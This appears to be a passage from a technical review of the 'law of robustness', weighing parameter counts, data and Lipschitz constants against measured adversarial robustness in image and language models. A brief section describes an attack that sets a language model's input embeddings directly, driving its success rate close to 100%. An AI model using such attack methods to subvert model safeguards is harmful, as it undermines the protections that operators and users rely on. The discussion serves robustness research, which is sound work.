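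More parameters wouldn't have helped the learner with one example, because a linear classifier can already represent the robust solution and the learner lacked information about θ. More data would provide that information, but it also increases nd, which raises the number of parameters the law requires if the labels are noisy and the model fits them exactly. Carmon and colleagues showed in 2019 that unlabelled data can provide much of the missing information.

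Some upper bounds have also become tighter. Peter notes that Xiao and colleagues (2024) proved a bound on the complexity of deep networks under attack that matches the best-known bound for the ordinary setting, without the extra factor of √d in earlier results. So the theory no longer gives reason to think that every robust learning problem is much harder than its ordinary counterpart, although some, like the Gaussian one, provably are.

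A network may need to be much larger to be robustly accurate over a whole population than over a training set. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult* (2022), by Binghui Li, Jikai Jin and others, proves that ReLU networks of moderate size can achieve high robust accuracy on the training data, but that for some distributions, achieving it on new data takes a number of parameters exponential in d. This can happen even when a flat boundary separates the two classes. Roughly speaking, points may lie so close to that boundary that their allowed perturbations cross it, so a robust classifier's boundary has to bulge around each one. A training set contains only n such points, while the population may contain exponentially many.

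By this standard, nd parameters can be far too few. But the bound is for a worst-case distribution in which every bulge is unrelated to the others. The same paper shows that if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, the required size is exponential only in the surface's dimension. For an intrinsic dimension of about 40, the estimate for ImageNet mentioned earlier, the required size could be enormous or manageable, depending on the constant in the exponent.

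Extra parameters can even make a model less robust. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived an exact formula for the robust error of random-feature models after adversarial training, in the limit where n, d and k grow in proportion, and found that high overparameterization can increase robust error on new data. Bombari and colleagues cite similar findings for linear models. Since p equals k in these random-feature models, nd/p grows in proportion to d, so they remain far below the size at which the law would allow a smooth fit to noisy data. Their features are also random and fixed, so the result doesn't show what happens in networks that learn their features. Adversarially trained image networks have often become more robust as they grew.

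### Predictive but fragile features

A rival explanation is that accurate models are brittle because the data contain patterns that predict the label well but that small changes can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) illustrated this with a simple model of data. In a version with numbers chosen for convenience, each input has one sturdy coordinate, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak coordinates, each averaging 0.03 times the label with a standard deviation of 1.

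Any single weak coordinate is nearly useless for predicting the label. But the average of all the weak coordinates has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.06 against the label reverses the mean of each weak coordinate, which makes this classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sturdy coordinate keeps its 95% accuracy under the same attack.

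A cleverer classifier can't avoid this conflict. Suppose a classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 99%. The sturdy coordinate is wrong for 5% of inputs, and the classifier is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least four fifths of that 5% right by following the weak coordinates instead of the sturdy one. After the attack, the two disagree on 95% of inputs, and the weak coordinates are now misleading. The classifier still follows them at least four fifths of the time, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%.

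The argument does not depend on the number of parameters. A larger model can at most learn the weak coordinates more precisely. The brittleness also does not come from fitting noise. The average of the weak coordinates, rescaled to output about +1 or −1, memorizes nothing and needs very few parameters, yet its sensitivity is about 33 by the measure of Bombari and colleagues. The law explains why memorizing noise makes a small model steep, but here the correct rule is itself steep, so a model that stops training at the noise level would be brittle too.

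Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested whether real images contain such patterns. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered test images far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have carried information that is also useful for classifying unaltered images.

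The experiment shows that networks use fragile patterns, but not whether the fragility comes from the data or from how training combines patterns. In the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, every cluster centre is a robust feature, and only the weighted sum of the centres is fragile. That sum predicts the label, so a network trained on slightly altered and relabelled examples would probably learn it and classify ordinary examples well. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks do something similar in practice, merging many robust, meaningful features into one that is predictive but fragile.

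One perturbation often fools many different networks. This would happen if the networks had all learned the same fragile patterns from the data, but Vardi and colleagues derive it from the bias of gradient descent alone, so it doesn't settle the question either.

Robustness means giving up some accuracy at any size if fragile patterns carry information that sturdy ones lack, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, but it need not if training merely combines sturdy features badly. People recognize most photographs accurately and aren't fooled by faint changes to the pixels, which suggests that for natural images a classifier can be both accurate and much more robust than current ones. That classifier might still need to be large, since recognizing a shape reliably may take more computation than adding up thousands of faint correlations. Ordinary training also doesn't favor recognizing shapes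 over using those correlations.

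## Image models: the predicted size and the measured robustness

Bubeck and Sellke connected their theorem with real data by multiplying the number of training images, n, by a guess at the data's effective dimension, d. If the labels were pure noise and the law's hidden constants were 1, nd would be the smallest number of parameters that allows a smooth fit.

MNIST has 60,000 training images. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between 900,000 and 9 million. Bubeck and Sellke compared this range with the adversarial training experiments of Mądry and colleagues on networks of several sizes. Robust accuracy on new images jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and rose to about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke consider their prediction far from perfect but much better than the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which they say gives a figure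 on the order of 10^4.

How much better the law does than the classical figure depends on which observed size is compared. The jump comes at 3.3 parameters per image, which is 3.3 times the classical figure of 60,000 parameters. The low end of the law's range is 4.5 times higher than the jump, so the jump is about equally far from both. Only the later gains fall inside the law's range.

A robust network smaller than the law's minimum isn't a counterexample, because MNIST's labels are mostly clean. If 2% of them were wrong, σ² would be about 0.08 for labels of +1 and −1, and the predicted range would fall to 70,000 to 700,000 parameters, which does contain the jump. But d and σ² can be chosen so freely that almost any result between 10^5 and 10^7 parameters would have seemed to agree with the law.

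The formula also doesn't describe a sudden jump, because the bound √(nd/p) falls gradually as parameters are added. A network that gives every digit the same answer is right about 10% of the time, so the jump probably marks the size at which adversarial training began to work.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke used n = 14 million images and an effective dimension d about 100 times smaller than the 200,000 numbers in each image. With d = 2,000, nd is 28 billion, and they give the predicted size as 10^10 to 10^11 parameters. Robust ImageNet models at the time had between 10^8 and 10^9 parameters, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that such models might be too small.

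The shortage disappears with the other cited estimate, an effective dimension of about 40. That makes nd only 560 million, well within the range of model sizes that already existed.

The choice of n matters too. The usual benchmark is ImageNet-1K, a subset of ImageNet with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists eight earlier robust models with 87 to 198 million parameters, all adversarially trained on this subset. All eight have more parameters than the subset's nd if d = 40 (51 million), but at least 13 times too few if d = 2,000 (2.6 billion).

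The table repeats the arithmetic for several training sets. For each one, the middle column uses Bubeck and Sellke's ImageNet ratio, a hundredth of the coordinates.

| Training images | nd with d = 40 | d = a hundredth of the coordinates | d = all coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 2 million | 1.5 million | 154 million |
| CIFAR-10 with 300 million synthetic images | 12 billion | 9.2 billion | 920 billion |
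| ImageNet-1K (1.28 million) | 51 million | 2.6 billion | 260 billion |
| Full ImageNet (14 million) | 560 million | 28 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 52 billion | 2.6 trillion | 260 trillion |

CIFAR-10 fits worst with the idea that robust models are too small. A standard network in this field, WideResNet-70-16, has 267 million parameters, or more than 5,000 per original training image. The total exceeds nd even if all 3,072 coordinates count as dimensions. If the constants are close to 1, the law allows a network of this size to fit the original images smoothly.

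The most robust networks now train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, produced by generative models in the style of CIFAR-10. This reverses the comparison, because a network of the same size then has about one parameter per image, so its parameter count is far below nd for any plausible d. By the formula, such networks should be much steeper than earlier ones if they fit the noise in all those images, but they are more robust.

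### Parameters, data and compute on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the usual attack rose from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked how far computing power could continue that trend. They trained 320 WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters, varying the loss, the activation, the length of training and the number of steps in the training attack. They also gave some of the networks a million synthetic images.

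They then took the best network at each level of training compute and fitted a curve:

robust accuracy = C × compute^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute raises an accuracy of 60% to 61.4%, and a hundred times as much raises it to 62.8%. Their best network reached 60.14%.

The curve measures compute rather than model size, and compute also increases with a longer attack or more passes through the data. No network in the study was trained on more than about a million distinct images. Details of the training procedure mattered at least as much as compute. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier network that had reportedly reached 63.58%, but got 59.92% with the same design and settings. That gap is larger than the gain on their curve from a hundredfold increase in compute. They also found that model size mattered more once synthetic images were available.

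Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the data much more widely. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. In these runs, with rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once. They measured the quality of the images by FID, a score for how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, with 0 meaning no difference. For perfect synthetic data, their fitted law has the form

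loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E

where the loss combines errors on clean and attacked images, and A, B and E are constants. The first term shrinks only with more parameters and the second only with more data, while E remains whatever the size of either. The exponents α and β came out nearly equal. A larger network on a fixed dataset therefore runs into the data term, and a larger dataset for a fixed network runs into the parameter term.

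As compute increases, it is best to increase parameters and images at about the same rate, with parameters growing as compute^0.48 and images as compute^0.52. For the worst generator, whose images had an FID of 35.54, another fit gave exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images. More images of that quality add little, so it is better to use most of the additional compute on parameters.

Under the best plan, the number of parameters per image stays almost constant, so √(nd/p) does too. Robust accuracy still improves steadily, so a falling lower bound on the Lipschitz constant can't be the reason.

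The law probably doesn't apply to these runs. A network that trains on each image only once can't memorize its label before being tested on it. Its error on training images, measured when it first processes them, is therefore the same as its error on new images from the same generator, which can't be below the noise level. Larger networks must be gaining robustness in some other way, perhaps by representing a better rule.

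At fixed compute, a smaller network can even be more robust. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. They estimate that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

Their largest run used 500 million training samples and a WideResNet with about 365 million parameters, an estimate based on the sizes of shallower versions. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. One sample in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image, so the network saw each real image roughly a thousand times and could have memorized it. Those repeats are not essential to high robust accuracy, since another of their networks reached 71.7% after training only on synthetic images. In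 October 2026, Brau and colleagues still named the 73.71% network as the best on CIFAR-10.

### The ceiling near 90%

The fitted law of Bartoldson and colleagues levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic data. They estimate that reaching that level would take around 10^30 operations, nearly a billion times as many as their largest run used. If the number of parameters kept growing as compute^0.48, the network would be about 20,000 times larger, with several trillion parameters. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it gives an idea of how slowly robust accuracy improves with scale.

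The ceiling may be due more to the test than to the networks. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, they estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%. In many of the images, the attack had either erased the original object or produced a recognizable object of another class. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer, for example, the answer "deer" still counts as an error.

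Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid, based on both human and GPT-4 answers. Without those images, their network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human study was small, its participants knew the project, and the images were designed to fool a network rather than people. Still, the close match between the original human estimate of 90.46% and the fitted ceiling suggests that part of the remaining error isn't caused by having too few parameters. If an allowed perturbation changes what the picture shows, a good classifier should change its answer.

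### A billion parameters on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues applied adversarial training to larger images, larger networks and far larger datasets. To reduce the computation, they first trained on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with stronger attacks. The largest datasets come from the web and have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image with its caption.

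They used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The three designs in the table, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, normally have about 87, 304 and 632 million parameters. Wang and colleagues list ViT-H at 304 million in one place, apparently by mistake. Robust accuracy is measured on ImageNet-1K under a 20-step attack that may change each colour value by up to 4 out of 255.

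| Network | Largest training set | Samples seen | Compute (10^19 operations) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.28 million | 0.29 billion | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | 1.28 million | 0.29 billion | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.28 million | 0.29 billion | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 0.29 billion | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 0.83 billion | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | 13 million | 0.83 billion | 8.1 | 60.5% |
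| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.6 billion | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 38.6 | 68.2% |

On the smallest dataset, going from ViT-B to ViT-L added 2.2 points, but doubling the size to ViT-H added only 0.2. With ten times as many images and longer training, the step from ViT-L to ViT-H added 2.2 points. Larger networks evidently need more data to benefit from their size, as on CIFAR-10.

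More varied data also helped by itself. ViT-L gained 1.4 points when Wang and colleagues trained it on 13 million images instead of 1.28 million, with the same compute and number of samples. Training longer on the 13 million images added another 2.2 points.

The largest gain, from 60.5% to 68.2% robust accuracy, came when ViT-H was trained on a hundred times as many images, with nearly five times the compute and no new parameters. Compared with the first ViT-H in the table, this model had about a thousandth as many parameters per image, so √(nd/p) was about 32 times as large, while robust accuracy was 13 points higher.

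After a final stage at higher resolution, ViT-H reached 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a ViT-g with 1.01 billion parameters reached 71.0%. The previous best was 59.6%, from a network with 197 million parameters and about a twelfth of the compute. ViT-g's extra parameters account for only 1.2 points of the improvement, and it used 1.6 times as much compute as ViT-H.

The gains also carried over to Euclidean perturbations, the kind the law is about, although the networks had not been trained on them. ViT-g was 70.4% accurate when an attacker could move an image by a distance of 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model. In 2025, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reported 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet-1K, half a point more than ViT-g, and attributed the result to synthetic images and larger models.

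These results neither confirm nor refute the prediction of 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, because Bubeck and Sellke never said what robust accuracy a "good" model would have. ViT-g has at most a tenth of the predicted number of parameters, and its accuracy still falls by about 13 points under attack, from 83.9% on clean images. But models improved greatly without approaching the predicted size, and data accounted for a large part of the improvement.

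### Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training doesn't control the Lipschitz constant L, so its results relate to the law only indirectly. Other research builds networks whose L is at most 1 however they are trained. L is at most the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, so keeping each of those at 1 is enough. The usual method is to make each weight matrix orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects its input without stretching any distance.

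With L fixed, a network can become more robust only by increasing its margins. The standard measure is certified accuracy, which no attack can lower. It is the share of new images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a chosen size.

A small network with L = 1 can be accurate. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports more than 90% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with fewer than 3 million parameters. This is consistent with the law because a network can give the right answer with a tiny margin, which guarantees almost no robustness. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) concludes from theory and experiment that networks with L = 1 have too little capacity to learn large margins.

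Their capacity does grow with size. In the paper on orthogonal convolutions, enlarging an older design from 2.6 million to 41.3 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 6 points. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled to 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods used much of their compute to keep the matrices orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead update each matrix by a small rotation, which takes little compute, and replace convolutions with simple shifts of the image features.

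Their cleanest test of size used 400 of ImageNet's classes and networks of a fixed depth. Only the width changed:

| Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. For networks of about a billion parameters, the choice between depth and width changed certified accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Of the experiments on image models, this one most resembles the law's trade-off, since L and the data stay fixed while p grows. It doesn't test the formula's square root, because certified accuracy counts the images beyond one radius and doesn't measure how fast typical radii grow.

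On all of ImageNet-1K, the network with 2 billion parameters had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1 and 41.2% at radius 0.14. An earlier design with 51 million parameters had 14.2% and 35.0% at the same radii. The two designs also differ in other ways, so only part of the improvement is due to size.

More parameters help less when data are scarce. These are the results of Hu and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

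| Parameters | Synthetic images | Unaltered images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic images, the larger network had higher certified accuracy at the smallest radius but lower accuracy at the other two. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to robust overfitting. Adding synthetic images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter network raised its certified accuracy by 6 to 12 points, depending on the radius. Doubling the network's size afterwards added between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

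Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. The paper on orthogonal convolutions cites Bubeck and Sellke for the view that robust training needs both more data and larger networks. The law supports only the need for larger networks. In its formula, more data make a smooth fit harder. The benefit of more data comes instead from learning a rule that holds for new images.

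A certified L also doesn't guarantee good results on the usual attack tests. The network in the paper on block reflector layers had 68 million parameters and L = 1, but an attacker who could change each colour value by 8 out of 255 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 21.0%. The best adversarially trained network keeps 73.71% under that attack without any bound on L. One reason is that the allowed change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about twelve times the smallest radius in the table above. Another may be that keeping L small everywhere reduces accuracy near real images, which is the only place the network needs it.

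### Measured Lipschitz constants

Does ordinary training use extra parameters to make a network smoother? In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) bounded L in networks trained without any constraint on it. The lower bound was the largest slope at any training image, and the upper bound was the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

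The upper bound is nearly useless for deep networks. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The lower bound seems much closer to the steepness that matters in practice. In a two-dimensional example, the lower bound was 136, and a dense search of the whole input space found a maximum of 144. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh took the thousand images with the steepest slopes, measured slopes at a million blends of them, and found that the slopes shifted upwards by a factor of less than two.

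Khromov and Singh then trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Both bounds rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell. The test error followed the same pattern, which researchers call double descent. They found similar curves for other architectures and datasets.

This agrees well with the law, which puts no limit on networks too small to fit the noise and is strictest for those that can barely fit it. The pattern also appears when the networks train on squared error. Fitting the labels then fixes the scale of the output, so the fall in L can't come only from shrinking all the scores, which would leave every answer unchanged. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) also found that an upper bound on L peaked near the smallest size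 that fits the data, for two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100.

Khromov and Singh also shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. At every level of noise, L rose and then fell as the networks became wider, and the widest networks fitted even completely random labels more smoothly than narrower ones. For a network of fixed width, L rose with the share of shuffled labels up to a point and then dropped. They argue that the network can no longer memorize so much noise and instead learns a smoother function that ignores it.

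These are the best measurements on real images of whether training finds smoother fits when they become possible, which the law does not settle. In these experiments it did, at least in part. Khromov and Singh did not compare the rate of the fall with √(nd/p), however, so the networks may still be far steeper than the smoothest fit of their size. Training can also make networks steeper. On a small one-dimensional dataset, the largest slope grew 63-fold during training in a network with layers of 256 neurons and still 40-fold in one with layers of 65,536.

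### Size without adversarial training

Ordinarily trained networks may become smoother as they grow, but they remain easy to fool. The ResNet-56 mentioned earlier lost its margin on one CIFAR-10 image within a distance of about 0.07. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 can move an image by up to 1.74, or 25 times as far. If the distance needed to erase the margin grew as the square root of the number of parameters, raising it from 0.07 to 1.74 would take about 600 times as many parameters on the same data.

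Direct evidence on large models is patchy, because studies usually compare networks that differ in design and data as well as in size. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested transformers with AutoAttack on ImageNet. The accuracy of one, T2T-ViT-14, fell from 80.1% to 12.9% at an attack radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Another, ViT-S/16, scored 35 points higher at that radius. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet attack allows changes about sixteen times as large.

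Pre-training on more unaltered images did not make the networks in that study more robust. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found that pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset made one family of transformers more robust and another less robust. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) compared transformers and convolutional networks of many sizes, and concluded that even ImageNet-21K was too small for the transformers' robustness to improve more with size than the convolutional networks' did.

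Changing how a single network is trained has a much clearer effect. *RobustART* (2021) trained the same ViT-B/16 in two ways and measured the share of images it classified correctly under the worst of several attacks. After ordinary training, that share was 22.3% for small perturbations and 0.06% for medium ones. After adversarial training, it was 51.7% and 22.3%. Both networks had the same number of parameters, so the first had enough for a more robust solution.

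Giving a trained model more compute for each answer can also make it more robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studied this in models that take both images and text. It found that the extra compute can improve robustness a great deal, but only if training has already equipped the model to follow security instructions on attacked inputs. Better results on ordinary inputs did not by themselves bring better results under attack. Most of the models it tested were small.

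## Language models: growth in size, data and robustness

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Since the smallest edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole token, it is not obvious what it would mean for a language model to be smooth.

### Small changes to a text

Language models first replace each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The rest of the model is a function of these numbers, so the Lipschitz constant L has its usual meaning, with distances measured between embeddings. The output can be the scores of the possible next tokens or the probabilities computed from them. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the probabilities change by at most half as much as the scores, so any bound on L for the scores also holds for the probabilities.

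L may still be infinite. In the attention step, each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard form of this step has no finite L if the embedding vectors can be arbitrarily long. The weights depend on products of the vectors, so when the vectors are long, a small change can make the average jump from one vector to another far away. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that this hardly matters in practice, because real inputs form a finite set and so their embeddings have bounded length.

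L also depends on the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves a bound on L for attention, which grows with the square root of the number of tokens. In BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, measured steepness grew more slowly, as the fourth root of the number of tokens, so a text 16 times as long would double it.

However, a finite L limits a model's response to text edits only weakly. Replacing a word with an unrelated one typically moves its embedding by more than the embedding's own length. Even L = 1 guarantees nothing useful over such a distance, as with unrelated points on the unit sphere. A good model should also react strongly to some edits, such as inserting "not" into an instruction.

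The attack closest to the law's idea of a small change sets a model's input embeddings directly. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this on OpenAI's models. The attacking vectors, whose length was not limited, grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings, and adding a few more brought the success rate close to 100%. Ordinary users can't do this, because they can submit only tokens.

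The theorem's other conditions also make it hard to apply to language models. These models train on cross-entropy, and the version of the law that Das and colleagues proved for this loss divides the bound by the number of outputs. For a language model, that number is the vocabulary size, which *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) puts at roughly 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. The proof also needs every predicted probability to be well above zero, but with 100,000 tokens at least one probability must be 0.00001 or less. And nobody has shown that text satisfies isoperimetry. The theorem as it stands therefore does not cover language models, though the counting argument behind it may still be a guide to what they can memorize.

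### Parameters per token

If each predicted token counts as one example, n is the number of training tokens. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studies two model families with published figures, Pythia and Qwen2.5.

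| Model | Parameters p | Training tokens n | Tokens per parameter | p/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, smallest | 14 million | 300 billion | 21,000 | 0.00005 |
| Pythia, largest | 12 billion | 300 billion | 25 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, smallest | 0.5 billion | 18 trillion | 36,000 | 0.00003 |
| Qwen2.5, largest | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 250 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 0.0005 |

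The tokens in a document depend on one another, so the number of independent examples may be closer to the number of documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the Llama model has about half a parameter per document.

By either count, these models have far fewer than the d parameters per example needed to fit pure noise smoothly. For the Llama model, the formula √(nd/p) comes to 43√d, so the model would have to be extremely steep if it had fitted the noise in its training text. It can't have done so, because it has too few parameters per token.

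### Noise that does not fit

Text contains noise in the law's sense because the words so far rarely determine the next one, so even a perfect predictor has a positive average loss. Developers commonly train on most of their text only once. As with the image networks trained on each image once, the model's average loss when it first processes a passage can't be below the noise level. But the theorem applies to the finished model, whose loss on earlier passages may have fallen since. How far that loss can fall depends on how much the model can store.

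Morris and colleagues measured this by training models of up to 20 million parameters on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information and no pattern to learn. They counted how many bits were saved by using the trained model to compress the data. As they added sequences, the savings rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

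The same reasoning limits how far a model's training loss can fall below the noise level. A model whose average loss on n training tokens is ε bits lower than a perfect predictor's could be used to compress the training text by nε extra bits, so its parameters must contain about nε bits of information about the text. At 3.6 bits each, the 8 billion parameters of the Llama model hold 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. A choice between two equally likely words carries one bit of noise, so the model could memorize about one such choice per 500 tokens.

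This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts. Even if the Llama model could use all 16 bits typically used to store each parameter, it would have less than 0.01 bits of capacity per token.

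The bound is proportional to the margin ε, so it nearly vanishes as well. In nats, the usual unit of cross-entropy loss, 0.002 bits is about 0.0013, which gives a bound of 0.0013 × 43√d, or 0.06√d. This figure has not been divided by the vocabulary size, and it assumes that the model uses its whole capacity to fit noise. For a model already at capacity, more data lowers the bound, because the share of the noise it can fit shrinks faster than √(nd/p) grows.

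Morris and colleagues also tested whether a model's loss reveals which texts it was trained on. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, enlarging the training set ninefold lowered the test's score from 96% to 55%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Their fitted curve predicts that the test will do no better than guessing at 100 or more tokens per parameter. Every model in the table above except the largest Pythia is in that range. For those models, the loss on an average training text should be practically the same as on new text, so it can't be noticeably below the noise level.

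The measured capacity is also relevant to the law's constants. In the earlier calculation, with WJ equal to a trillion, each parameter counted for about 45 bits. If training can use only 3.6 of them, it can reach far fewer functions than the proof assumes, and a bound for trained networks alone, which nobody has proved, could be about three and a half times higher.

### Repeated text and fine-tuning

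An average over trillions of tokens can hide memorized passages. A model may memorize, almost word for word, a text that appears many times in its data, while storing next to nothing about the rest. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all the facts in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. If a million passages are repeated often enough for the Llama model to memorize them, it has 8,000 parameters for each. The model's loss on such passages may be below the noise level.

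Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, so the ratio of parameters to data is much higher. Howe and colleagues turned language models into classifiers by training them for three passes over 20,000 examples. Their smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, had 380 parameters per example, and their largest, with 11.6 billion, had 580,000. If each token's embedding has about 5,000 coordinates, a text of 100 tokens has 500,000 coordinates. By the law's formula, the largest model therefore had more than enough parameters for a smooth fit, even if every coordinate counts as a dimension.

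Many developers fine-tune only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. The fixed weights don't depend on the new data, so only the adapter's parameters count in the law. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per adapter parameter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and treats this as a lower bound. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could store 1,000 bits about each of 20,000 examples, far more than it needs to memorize every label.

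Language models therefore don't usually satisfy both the premise that a model has too few parameters and the premise that it has fitted the noise. In the first long phase of training, they have few parameters per example but can't fit the noise. In fine-tuning they can fit it, but they usually have plenty of parameters to do so smoothly.

### Transformers with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) examines how smooth a language model can be while still predicting text well. The researchers limited L throughout training by capping, after every step, how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. In an ordinary transformer, each block adds its output to its input, so even a block with L = 1 can double the network's L. After 24 such blocks, the bound is 2^24, or about 17 million. The researchers also replaced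 this addition with a weighted average of the input and output, which keeps L at 1 as long as the block and its inputs stay within set limits.

They trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. The table gives the share of tokens predicted correctly in new text and the largest number that appeared inside the network on a sample of 393,000 tokens.

| Guaranteed bound on L | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest internal value |
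|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

With a bound of 10, the model lost almost half of its accuracy. Matching the ordinary model took four times as many training tokens and a bound of 10^264. That bound is useless as a guarantee because computer arithmetic can't resolve changes anywhere near as small as 10^(−264). The model's true L may be vastly smaller, because the bound combines the worst case for each layer and the small internal values suggest that the model operates far from those worst cases.

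A bound of this kind can be tighter. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, also simply multiplied the layers' Lipschitz constants, but chose an activation function suited to this method. Their networks, which were not large language models, did better than those trained with more refined methods at most of the bounds they tested.

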